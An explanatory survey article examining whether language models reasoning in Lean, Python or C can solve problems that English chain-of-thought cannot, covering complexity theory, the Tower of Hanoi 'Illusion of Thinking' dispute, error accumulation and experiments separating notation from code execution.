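# Whether reasoning in Lean, Python or C lets language models solve problems that English reasoning cannot

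## What the claim is and what would show it to be true

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Given a hard question, a present-day model usually writes out its reasoning in English before it answers. It can also write its reasoning in a formal language, which has a grammar and meaning exact enough for a machine to run or check the result. Python and C are formal languages for computation, and Lean is one for both computation and mathematical proof.

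Systems that write in Lean, Python or C have solved problems on which English-only reasoning had failed. But these systems usually differ from English reasoners in more than language. A computer runs their programs, a checker examines their proofs, and their developers have often trained them on work that machines graded. The claim that formal languages let models solve what English reasoning cannot is therefore unclear about whether the language or the other differences explain the success, and about what "cannot" means.

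### Models, interpreters and proof checkers

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most of these models, does a limited amount of computation per token, so a model that must answer at once gets one pass through its layers, however hard the question. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) argued that this partly explained why models struggled with long addition and with predicting a program's output. They had models write the intermediate steps first, in text they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, then the answer, 86. The written carry serves as memory, and a longer problem gets more text and therefore more computation.

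Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large models to write out similar working by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they called this working a chain of thought, meaning "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". The term overlaps with "scratchpad", which covers any text a model writes for its own use, in any language. A chain of thought is the series of steps a model writes before an answer, normally in English.

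An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions and returns the output. (For C, a compiler first translates the whole program into machine instructions, and the processor runs those.) This is execution. Simulation looks much like it on the page, but the model works out in its own text what the program would do, and it can make a mistake at any line. Nye and colleagues also trained models to simulate Python programs by copying out each line in the order the program would reach it, with the values of the variables after each one.

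A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof and determines whether the proof establishes the statement. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. People usually write Lean proofs with tactics, which are commands that build the proof piece by piece. According to the Lean reference manual, every tactic produces a term in a small core logic, and a minimal program called the kernel checks that term. A bug in a tactic can therefore make a valid proof fail, but it cannot cause the kernel to accept an invalid proof.

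### One problem, three ways

Here is an English proof that n(n + 1) is even for every natural number n. If n is even, then n = 2k for some whole number k, and the product is 2 × k(n + 1). If n is odd, then n + 1 = 2k for some whole number k, and the product is 2 × nk. Either way, the product is twice a whole number.

The proof covers infinitely many numbers with two cases, but only a careful reader can tell whether each step is right. Checking the steps takes a few seconds here, but a long proof from a language model is harder to check because its false sentences can be as fluent as its true ones.

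A test in Python is shorter:

```python
for n in range(1_000_000):
    assert n * (n + 1) % 2 == 0
```

The interpreter divides each product by 2 and stops with an error if a remainder ever turns up. None does. That establishes a million cases without relying on the model's arithmetic, and it leaves every larger n open. A close relative of the same formula shows why this matters: n(n + 1) + 41 is a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, and at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A C version brings a trap of its own. With ordinary 32-bit signed integers the product overflows at n = 46,341, and from there on the C standard no longer guarantees what the program does. (One could rescue the test by observing that the answer depends only on whether n is even, so that n = 0 and n = 1 settle everything. But that observation is a piece of reasoning, and the program does not contain it.)

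In Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem product_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  rw [Nat.even_mul, Nat.even_add_one]
  exact Classical.em _
```

The part before `:=` is the statement and the rest is the proof. The `rw` line rewrites "the product is even" as "n is even or n + 1 is even", then rewrites "n + 1 is even" as "n is not even". This leaves "n is even or n is not even", which the last line proves by the law of excluded middle. The proof is this short because it draws on Mathlib, a community library of over a million lines of formalized mathematics, according to the Lean website. Mathlib already contains this theorem, and LeanSearch, a search engine for the library, lists it with essentially the same proof.

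Lean's acceptance covers every n, as the English argument does, and nobody has to follow the proof to rely on it. Somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one, because Lean can establish only that it has a proof, as the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs warns. This check is trivial for evenness but can be the hard part for a research theorem that rests on pages of new definitions. A smaller problem is that a proof may depend on an extra axiom or on a lemma whose author left `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. One command lists the axioms behind a theorem and exposes both. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs among the possibly malicious ones, and for those it recommends a tool called comparator, which matches the theorem against a trusted copy and can run the proof through several independently written kernels.

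Formalization, the translation of an English statement or proof into a formal language, also adds difficulty. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of discussions among Lean users, a beginner tried to prove nearly the same fact, that n² + n is twice some whole number. The plan to treat even and odd n separately was sound, but Lean rejected the code.

### How models came to write programs and proofs

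In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) built GPT-f, an early language-model prover for a formal language called Metamath. For each open goal, the model proposed up to 32 steps, a verifier rejected the invalid ones, and the search continued from the rest until no goals remained. The approach was attractive partly because a verifier also makes it possible to generate new training data automatically.

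Program-aided prompting dates from November 2022. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model read a word problem and write a Python program, which an interpreter then ran to calculate the answer. For example, if Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, a chain of thought ends with the model writing "5 + 6 = 11". With PAL, the model writes a program that stores 5 in one variable and 2 * 3 in another and adds them, and the interpreter computes 11. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) posted much the same method shortly afterwards in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argued that language models make arithmetic mistakes, cannot solve harder equations such as cubics, and need far too much text to write out many repeated steps. Errors also accumulate, so if each addition is correct 90% of the time, fifty in a row are all correct less than 1% of the time.

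Both methods mostly ran one program per problem. Their successors mix programs into the reasoning, a development that *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (2025) traces from PAL through a system called ToRA. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes this tool-integrated reasoning as a loop. At each turn the model writes either English or code. If it writes code, a sandbox (an isolated computer environment) runs it and adds the output or an error message to the text the model reads next. Variables persist between turns, so the model can build on earlier results. Without the code turns, the loop would be ordinary chain of thought.

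Models now do this routinely. In that 2026 work, two open models, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, ran code on 99.7% and 66.4% of the competition problems, respectively. Lean has also become routine, and the Lean website's 2026 news items include research-level results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with Lean proofs.

### Four things that change at once

The notation is the language the steps are written in, whether or not anything runs or checks them. A model can write Python that is never run. *Code to Think, Think to Code* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, puts such code-like text in its own category, separate from programs that run once and programs interleaved with prose. In *Chain of Code* (2023), an interpreter ran the lines of a solution that it could execute, and the language model simulated the others, such as a call to a function that judges whether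 a remark is sarcastic.

Executing code spares the model the calculation but doesn't help it understand the problem. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter runs a wrong program just as accurately as a right one. If the model misreads Roger's purchase as 3 cans, the interpreter will do the arithmetic correctly and return 14, which is the wrong answer.

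Checking means using a machine to determine whether a step or proof is valid. It is easy to confuse with execution because a machine does both, but an interpreter returns a value without determining whether that value answers the question. Definitions of formal reasoning vary. The blogger gasstationmanager, in *Thoughts on Informal and Formal Reasoning*, calls reasoning formal when the reasoner can get feedback from a verifier such as Lean, whatever language the steps are in. By that definition, a model that writes a Lean proof but cannot compile it is reasoning informally.

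Training is the hardest factor to see from outside because it happens before the test begins. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. Formally, training maximizes the average of v(x, y) − β·KL, where v is the reward for answer y to problem x, KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting. Programs and Lean proofs suit this method well because machines can grade them, but machines can also grade an English chain of thought that ends in a number. And a model may keep what it learned from graded programs when it reasons in English. Comparing a specialized Lean prover with a general English reasoner therefore compares their training as well as their languages.

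To separate the effects of notation, execution, checking and training, experiments need to change one at a time. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that the usual comparison, English against executed code, changes both notation and execution. They add a third condition, in which the model writes a program and then simulates it in its own text. Any gap between English and simulated code is due to notation, and any gap between simulated and executed code is due to execution. In their tests, changing the notation alone added almost nothing. To isolate checking, an experiment can give a Lean-writing model its error messages in one condition and withhold them from the same model in the other. To isolate training, it can train two copies of one model on the same problems in different languages, then test both with the same tools.

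### Three meanings of "cannot"

The strongest version of the claim is that English reasoning could never reach the answer, at any length. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) defines a model's support as the set of all texts that it produces with probability above zero. By this definition, there is almost nothing that English reasoning cannot solve, because a model that samples in the ordinary way gives every token some probability, and a lucky guess would count. (The paper also uses a version with a minimum probability.) A claim worth testing is that no English procedure, however long, reliably reaches the answer. Only a mathematical proof about what a class of models can compute with unlimited written steps can establish that. A reliable English method for the problem would refute it.

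A weaker reading is that English reasoning cannot solve some problems within a token budget, the limit on how much text the model may write. Lin and Xu define feasible support as the strategies a model can carry out within a budget B, which counts the prompt, the model's own text and whatever passes to and from the tool. Their plainest example is checking each of ten million numbers. A Python loop that does this takes a few dozen tokens, while narrating the checks in English at, say, ten tokens a number takes a hundred million. The way to test this reading is to give the same model problems of increasing size under several budgets. If length is the obstacle, English should fall behind code as the problems grow and recover as the budget increases.

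Two things complicate this reading. First, the budget counts only text, so it leaves out the interpreter's ten million operations. That is reasonable when asking what a system can do, but less so when asking what a notation contributes. Second, Lin and Xu's definition concerns strategies, and a problem may still be solvable when one strategy is out of reach, since a shorter one may exist. For example, the English proof about n(n + 1) needs two cases, while the loop goes through a million.

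Most reports of success and failure support only the weakest reading of "cannot", that a given model did not solve the problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is the average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where n is the number of attempts drawn for a problem, c is the number that are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Treating the 2 in 10 as the true success rate gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and that shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. The attempts must be independent draws from the model on the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

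Large values of k help distinguish problems a model rarely solves from those it never solves, though even a thousand straight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. If a tool raises pass@1 but not pass@1000, it has made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. A fair test of this reading gives one model the same problems, attempts and budget, with and without the formal language. Comparing last year's English-only model with this year's Lean system does not isolate the effect of the language, and a result for one model may not hold for the next.

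### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what written steps can compute and how many steps a computation needs, which bears on the two stronger readings. Prompting experiments hold the model fixed, so they can separate the effect of the notation from the effect of running the code. Training experiments can show whether learning to reason in code lastingly changes a model. Experiments on proofs can compare Lean, English and mixtures of the two on the same theorems. Competitions show how well whole systems do on new problems, but seldom why. Pattern puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few examples, can show whether it helps to write the rule as a program and test it on those examples by running it. Records of constructions and algorithms found by running programs can establish that execution produced something new, but not that English reasoning would have failed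 to produce it. For research-level proofs, the record can show whether Lean was used to find the argument or only to confirm it afterwards. Studies of models' internal workings, and of reasoning in human languages other than English, can show how much the written language affects the model's internal computation.

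## Theory: what written reasoning can compute and what it costs

In the strongest sense, saying that a language model "cannot" solve a problem is a claim about what that kind of machine can compute. Theorists of computation can test such claims by treating the transformer as a mathematical object and asking which problems it could solve, on inputs of every length, with the best possible weights. They count the tokens in its chain of thought as a resource, like time or memory.

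### With and without written steps

If a ball is under one of five cups and somebody swaps pairs of cups n times, following the ball takes one small update per swap. For large n, the updates far outnumber the layers of a transformer, which is a problem if it must answer without writing out intermediate steps. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems such a model can solve within a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows, at most polynomial size, and gates that may take majority votes. Such circuits can perform many steps in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. The cup problem lies outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, and most theorists think the two differ.

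The same limit applies to school mathematics. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies bracketed arithmetic and systems of linear equations, both modulo a fixed prime so that every number is a single token. Its impossibility theorem for arithmetic assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ and that the model stores each internal value to about log n bits, where n is the input length. Under these assumptions, for any number of layers L and any polynomial Q, there is an input length n at which no transformer with L layers and width up to Q(n) can answer every arithmetic problem directly, without writing intermediate steps. A second theorem gives the same result for systems of linear equations.

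Writing out intermediate steps removes this obstacle. Feng and colleagues constructed a five-layer transformer, with a width that does not depend on n, that writes out a correct solution to every arithmetic problem by simplifying one operation at a time. Four layers are enough for equations. Each token becomes input to the next pass, so the effective depth of the computation grows with the length of the text. When Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on these tasks, those that answered directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while those that learned from written steps solved the tasks and also handled longer inputs.

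How much text is enough? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answered by comparing written tokens with the steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealized computer, which follows a finite set of rules and reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape. Write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can decide with t(n) written tokens on an input of length n, and TIME(t(n)) for those that a Turing machine can decide in about t(n) steps. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors on the right,

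TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

The left half comes from a construction that uses one token for each step of the Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. The transformer never writes out the tape. It finds the symbol at the current position by adding up the past movements and then attending to the most recent token that records a write there.

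| Tokens written, for input length n | What a transformer can decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Whether a string has more 1s than 0s |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n memory | No known problem where these steps help |
| About n | At least everything a finite-state machine can | Following the ball under the cups |
| About n² | At least everything a Turing machine can in n² steps | Whether one-way streets connect two places |
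| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time (the class P) | Solving linear equations |

The construction assumes a somewhat idealized transformer. Attention must average evenly over the positions with the highest score, a token must not attend to itself, the normalization inside each layer is slightly more general than usual, and numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length. On precision, *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that written steps also help when precision is finite. A bigger reservation, which Merrill and Sabharwal state, is that training may never find suitable weights, even if they exist.

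Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, avoided that reservation by using a model that Google had already trained, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They reduced a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, to 2,027 rules. Each rule uses two neighbouring symbols in a long string to determine what to add at the end, and the window then moves along by one symbol. With a single prompt and random sampling turned off, the model applied every rule correctly. Because these rules fully define the machine, the prompted model can run any program, given unlimited text. Running programs this way would be very inefficient. On a string of n symbols, moving the simulated machine's head one place to the left takes 2n calls to the model, and moving it one place to the right takes on the order of n³, or around a billion calls for a string of a thousand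 symbols.

### Why the choice of language drops out

Nothing in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction depends on what the tokens look like. Replace each one with an English phrase such as "enter state 4, write 1, move left" and a transformer can still do the same computation, with a few times as much text. A line of Python would serve equally well. Their upper bound is just as indifferent to vocabulary. So if nothing runs the code, switching from English to Python saves at most a constant factor on the simulation and brings no new class of problems within reach. (This is about the best possible weights. A particular trained model may still be better at following Python than English, or worse, and only experiments can settle that.)

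An interpreter doesn't enlarge the class of solvable problems either, because a model with unlimited text could write out every step the interpreter performs. But the interpreter saves the model from writing those steps, and the right half of the formula gives the minimum saving. If every method for a problem takes at least T machine steps, with T much larger than n², then a transformer without an interpreter must write at least about √T tokens, up to constant and logarithmic factors. A problem that needs a trillion machine steps would therefore take at least roughly a million tokens in any notation, while the program that performs those steps may be ten lines long. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* also cites work deriving lower bounds on the length of the chain for particular algorithmic problems.

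### Twenty discs

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever placing a disc on a smaller one. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, gives the usual recursive method: move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest to the third peg, then move the others on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Twenty discs take 1,048,575 moves. At ten tokens a move, writing them out takes about 10.5 million tokens.

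In Python the method is:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print(n, source, target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(20, 0, 2, 1)
```

That is about a hundred tokens. The hundred-thousandfold saving comes from having a machine expand the short description into the long list. The notation can't account for it, because the English description of the method is no longer than the Python.

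The amount of written reasoning needed also depends on which question is asked about the puzzle. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a direct rule for the nth move. The position of the last 1 in the binary form of n identifies the disc, and each disc goes round the three pegs in a fixed order. For move 700,000 of the 20-disc game, 700,000 is 2⁵ × 21,875, so its last 1 is sixth from the right and the sixth-smallest disc moves. That disc has already moved 10,937 times, which is two more than a multiple of three, so it goes from the middle peg back to the first. A few lines of English are therefore enough to find a single move, but the full list requires writing about a million moves.

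### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 the Tower of Hanoi became the centre of an argument about whether language models reason at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested models on it and three other puzzles, all adjustable in size. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line must change places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another's agent unless their own agent is there. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had no tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens.

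On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight discs. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills and had trouble following logical steps even when given them.

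Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen objected that the longest solutions could not fit into the allowed output. One model had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, yet Apple had scored models as failing those cases. When Lawsen asked several models for a Lua function that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials.

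The length objection is weaker than it first looked. Lawsen's original calculation assumed that a model had to write out the growing list of moves again at every step, which would have put the limit near the observed collapse. In the corrected version, 64,000 tokens can hold the moves for about 12 discs, and the models were failing well before that. Lawsen then suggested that the models had stopped early rather than run out of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues replied in their revised paper that with eight discs, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, which stopping early can't explain. The revised paper also dropped the Hanoi cases above 12 discs and the River Crossing cases with six or more pairs, and noted that the models had mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings.

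Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position, so that no single answer was long. The model still failed at around eight discs. On River Crossing, when given only solvable cases, it got as many as 100 pairs across in a boat for four. That case is simpler than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over. The model also had little trouble with the boat for two, where Apple's models had failed at three pairs. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. So output limits don't explain the Hanoi failures, and the River Crossing failures were partly Apple's mistake and partly specific to the models it had chosen.

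Other critics thought the problem was the ban on tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) at Pfizer accepted Apple's data in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* but argued that the test setup confounded the conclusion. According to the news site The Decoder, models in the Pfizer team's experiments solved harder puzzles once they had tools. Shojaee and colleagues answered that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one shows little about a model's reasoning. They compared the objection to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it.

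*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) is the most informative follow-up. It tested four models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families on the same puzzles under several conditions, with five attempts at each. For 9, 11 and 13 discs, every model scored zero both when it wrote out the moves as text and when it wrote code and then simulated that code itself. When a Python interpreter ran the code, every model scored five out of five. This is what we would expect if, at least on this puzzle, running the code accounts for the difference and notation contributes nothing.

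Python did not help on every puzzle. No model solved Checker Jumping in any condition, even with three checkers a side, where the solution has 15 moves and a simple exhaustive search would find it. The models had an interpreter but did not write a working program for it. In Blocks World, the two models trained to reason at length solved every size with Python, while their ordinary counterparts succeeded in one or two attempts out of five. The River Crossing scores are hard to trust. Song and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in four out of five attempts with up to 13 pairs, using Apple's boat sizes, but 13 pairs cannot cross with those boats.

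Both sides were right, but they tested different abilities. Apple tested whether a model can carry out a long procedure in its own text, and the models of 2025 could not do so reliably. Lawsen tested whether a model can state the procedure, and it could. Neither result shows that the models couldn't reason, and the disc counts will soon be out of date as models improve.

### How errors accumulate

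A mundane candidate explanation for much of the collapse is that a small chance of error at each step compounds over a long chain. The Alignment Forum post *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticizes passing over such explanations in favour of the grand hypothesis under test. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of s steps is right with probability pˢ. With p = 0.999, that probability falls to one half at 693 steps, 37% at 1,000 and 0.0045% at 10,000.

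A constant error rate per move can look like a sudden collapse when accuracy is plotted against the number of discs. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Apple's eight-disc Tower of Hanoi problems. An accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce that figure, and would give 43% at seven discs, 3% at nine and 0.1% at ten. A constant error rate would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since knowing the method doesn't prevent slips in carrying it out.

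Shojaee and colleagues rejected a version of this explanation because the collapse remained when they turned off random sampling. But a model that always picks its most likely token can still be wrong at one position in a thousand, so their test rules out bad luck in sampling, not the accumulation of errors. They also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but got past move 100 with 10. The simple formula assumes a constant error rate, which would put the first mistake at about the same place in both. Errors evidently also depend on the problem and on what the model has already written.

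Now suppose a checker catches every wrong step and lets the model try again, and each new try is also right with probability 0.999. With up to two tries per step, a step fails one time in a million, and a 10,000-step chain succeeds 99% of the time. With three tries, even a million-step chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. A 10,000-step chain needs only about ten repeats on average. The gain depends on checking every step. If the checker examines only the finished chain and the model starts again after each failure, it will need about 22,000 complete attempts on average, or 221 million steps.

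A checker that misses some errors helps much less. If it misses one error in ten, about one accepted step in 10,000 is still wrong, and the chance that the whole 10,000-step chain is correct falls back to 37%.

Text alone can also correct errors, but this takes more computation. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated each step until one answer led every other by three votes. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the wrong one wins a step is 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ), where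 p is the chance that a given vote is right and k is the required lead. With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes would solve the whole puzzle about 35% of the time, and a lead of three 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The model worked out every move, while an ordinary program passed the positions along and counted the votes. So written reasoning can get through a million steps, but it took more than three million model calls to do what seven lines of Python do in one run. Voting needs at least three calls per step, whereas with a perfect checker barely more than one would be enough. Voting also relies on the model not repeatedly getting the same step wrong. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, Meyerson and colleagues found no step that the model got wrong both times, but on the full puzzle one step took 18 rounds of voting.

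Checking steps cannot repair a bad plan. A program that tests only whether Hanoi moves are legal will accept a player who moves the smallest disc back and forth forever. Something similar happened when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini try to solve the puzzle in conversation. In most trials the pair made no illegal moves but got stuck in loops. Retrying also doesn't help at a step the model gets wrong every time.

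A checker also cannot detect that the problem itself is wrong. Apple's simulator could check every boat trip correctly, but the puzzle with six pairs and a three-person boat had no solution. An interpreter offers even less protection. In *From Proof to Program* (2025), access to an interpreter raised final-answer accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but the models' reasoning became shallower and narrowed to what the tool could compute. That may be a good trade for a question with a numerical answer, but it is a poor one when the task is to produce a proof.

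### Which reading of "cannot" the theory supports

A suitable transformer can compute anything a program can by writing out intermediate steps, and those steps can be in English. In principle, then, English reasoning of some length can solve any problem that reasoning in Lean, Python or C can. This requires unlimited text and weights that training may not produce, but the same conditions apply to a model that reasons in Python and can't run the code.

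Theory does support the interpretation about budgets, as long as a machine executes the code. A short program can produce an answer that is too long to write out, or finish a computation that would take more written steps than any realistic budget allows. Lin and Xu similarly prove that tool use expands what a model can reach within a budget. These results don't show that unexecuted Python or unchecked Lean has more than a constant-factor advantage over English.

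These theorems do not apply to the weakest reading of "cannot", that a given model did not solve a given problem. They concern what a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, and a trained model may do far worse in one language than in another.

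## Prompting experiments that separate the notation from its execution

Prompting experiments can show how a particular trained model performs in each language, which the theorems do not establish. Tong and colleagues ran the most direct of these experiments, the comparison of English reasoning, simulated code and executed code.

### The three-route experiment

On the English route, the prompt forbids code, and the model writes its reasoning and then its answer. On the simulation route, the model writes a Python function that solves the problem, then works out in prose what the function would return. On the execution route, a Python interpreter runs that exact function.

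The 40 tasks come from two public benchmarks, CLRS-30 and NP-Hard-Eval, and from a suite that Tong and colleagues built. They include arithmetic, sorting, string matching, shortest paths and optimization problems such as the travelling salesman. Every problem has one correct answer that a program can check. Each of six models attempted 1,113 problems three times, with different random seeds, for 20,034 attempts per route. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral, a model specialized for code.

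English reasoning got 17.21% of the answers right, simulated code 17.37% and executed code 48.84%. The gain from English to simulated code, which measures the effect of notation, was 0.15 percentage points when calculated from unrounded scores, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to +0.61. That interval includes zero and excludes any average benefit much above half a point. Execution added 31.47 points over simulated code, with an interval from 29.20 to 33.71.

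Switching from English to simulated code had little effect on any of the six models, with changes ranging from a 1.2-point drop for GPT-4o-mini to a 0.8-point gain for Codestral. Executing the code raised every model's score, by 23.5 to 36.9 points. It made the largest difference on the hardest optimization problems, where scores were 17.6% with English, 16.8% with simulated code and 69.7% with executed code.

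Ten of the 40 tasks scored zero on all three routes. Some of these were sorting tasks, and a sorting program is easy to write, so the zeros suggest a fault in the question format or the grading. These ten tasks provide no evidence about notation, but they account for only 106 of the 1,113 problems, and leaving them out would raise the notation effect only to about 0.17 points.

### Where the 31 points come from

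A short derivation shows what the gap between simulation and execution consists of. Let C be the event that running the model's program gives the right answer. Let e be the chance that the model's simulation is wrong when C holds, and r the chance that it is right when C fails. The execution route is wrong exactly when C fails, so its error rate is P(not C). The simulation route is wrong in two kinds of case, and its error rate is P(C)·e + P(not C)·(1 − r). Subtracting one from the other gives

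error(simulation) − error(execution) = P(C)·e − P(not C)·r.

The first term on the right is the share of attempts in which the program was right but the model got its output wrong. The second is the share in which the program was wrong or crashed but the model reached the right answer. Tong and colleagues measured the first at 33.08% and the second at 1.61%. The difference is 31.47 percentage points, which matches the gap in accuracy.

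The same figures give e and r. Running the program gave the right answer in 48.84% of attempts, so e is 33.08/48.84, or about 68%. These models therefore got the output wrong about two times in three when they had written a program that would have given the right answer. Similarly, r is 1.61/51.16, or about 3%, so they almost never reached the right answer after writing a bad program.

Among the programs that failed, 70% ran to the end and returned a wrong answer. The others had syntax errors (9%), crashed (12%) or ran out of time (9%).

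*CodeReasoner* (2025) found the same weakness. It examined 50 cases in which a small model failed to predict a program's output. In 47, the model interpreted the code correctly but made a mistake while stepping through it. One model described a program correctly, then treated the string "biec" as containing the letter a, entered a loop it should have skipped, and returned "boic".

### Why code should be no worse than English

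Tong and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why switching to code should do no harm. Suppose that a written solution has a core B, which determines the answer, and surface detail U, which does not. In a problem that builds up its answer from smaller cases, the core is the rule for combining cases, the starting values and the final question. Variable names and turns of phrase are surface detail. The right answer is a linear function of the core plus noise, Y = θ·B + ε. Code and English share the same core, but English has more ways to say the same thing, so

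U(English) = U(code) + η,

where η is extra variation that averages zero whatever the core and the code look like. Now take any reader that predicts the answer with a linear formula, a·B + v·U. Its expected squared error is a part that depends only on the core, plus the average of (v·U)². Going from code to English adds the average of (v·η)² to the second part, and a square can't be negative. So no linear reader does worse on code than on English.

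This argument nearly assumes its conclusion, because its premise is that the code contains everything relevant and English adds only noise. The premise is false if writing in English leads a model to include something relevant that it would not have put in a program. The argument also can't be used to predict how much code should help, because a reader that ignores surface detail (v = 0) does equally well with either.

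Tong and colleagues tested the assumption that a program contains everything relevant. If it does, an English translation of the program should help a model as much as reasoning the model wrote in English from the start. For each of three of their models, they sampled 1,000 problems and gave the model the question alone, the question with its original English reasoning, or the question with an English translation of its program. Both kinds of reasoning raised accuracy, by amounts that did not differ significantly.

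A closer look at Claude Haiku 4.5 weakens that result. The model scored 32.7% on the question alone and 55.7% with its original English reasoning. With that reasoning translated into code, it scored 42.4% when the translation prompt contained no examples and 50.0% when it contained five. In a separate run with ten examples, it scored 52.0% with translated code and 56.5% with the original English. Poor translation may explain why the scores with code were lower, since the gap shrank as the number of examples increased. But English reasoning may also include calculations that the model has already done, whereas a program contains only the instructions for doing them.

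### How far the result reaches

The six main models were small, old or both by 2026, so Tong and colleagues also tested two frontier models on 350 of the problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in English, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The six main models showed the same pattern but gained more from execution.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 don't show whether notation helps a frontier model, because the three scores cover very different numbers of answers. Opus scored 52.7% on 330 answers in English, 73.4% on 158 in simulation and 77.5% on 138 with execution. Taken at face value, these scores break the pattern and imply that notation alone added 21 points. However, the scoring apparently left out answers that it could not parse. If every missing answer counts as wrong, the scores become 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, and English is highest. For GPT-5.4, the same correction changes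 only the execution score, to 50.0%.

The derivation predicts that better models will gain less from execution, because e falls and the first term shrinks as a model simulates code more accurately. Larger problems should make that term grow again, and in the main experiment the execution route's advantage did increase as the numbers got longer and the tables bigger. The step-count theorems lead to the same expectation.

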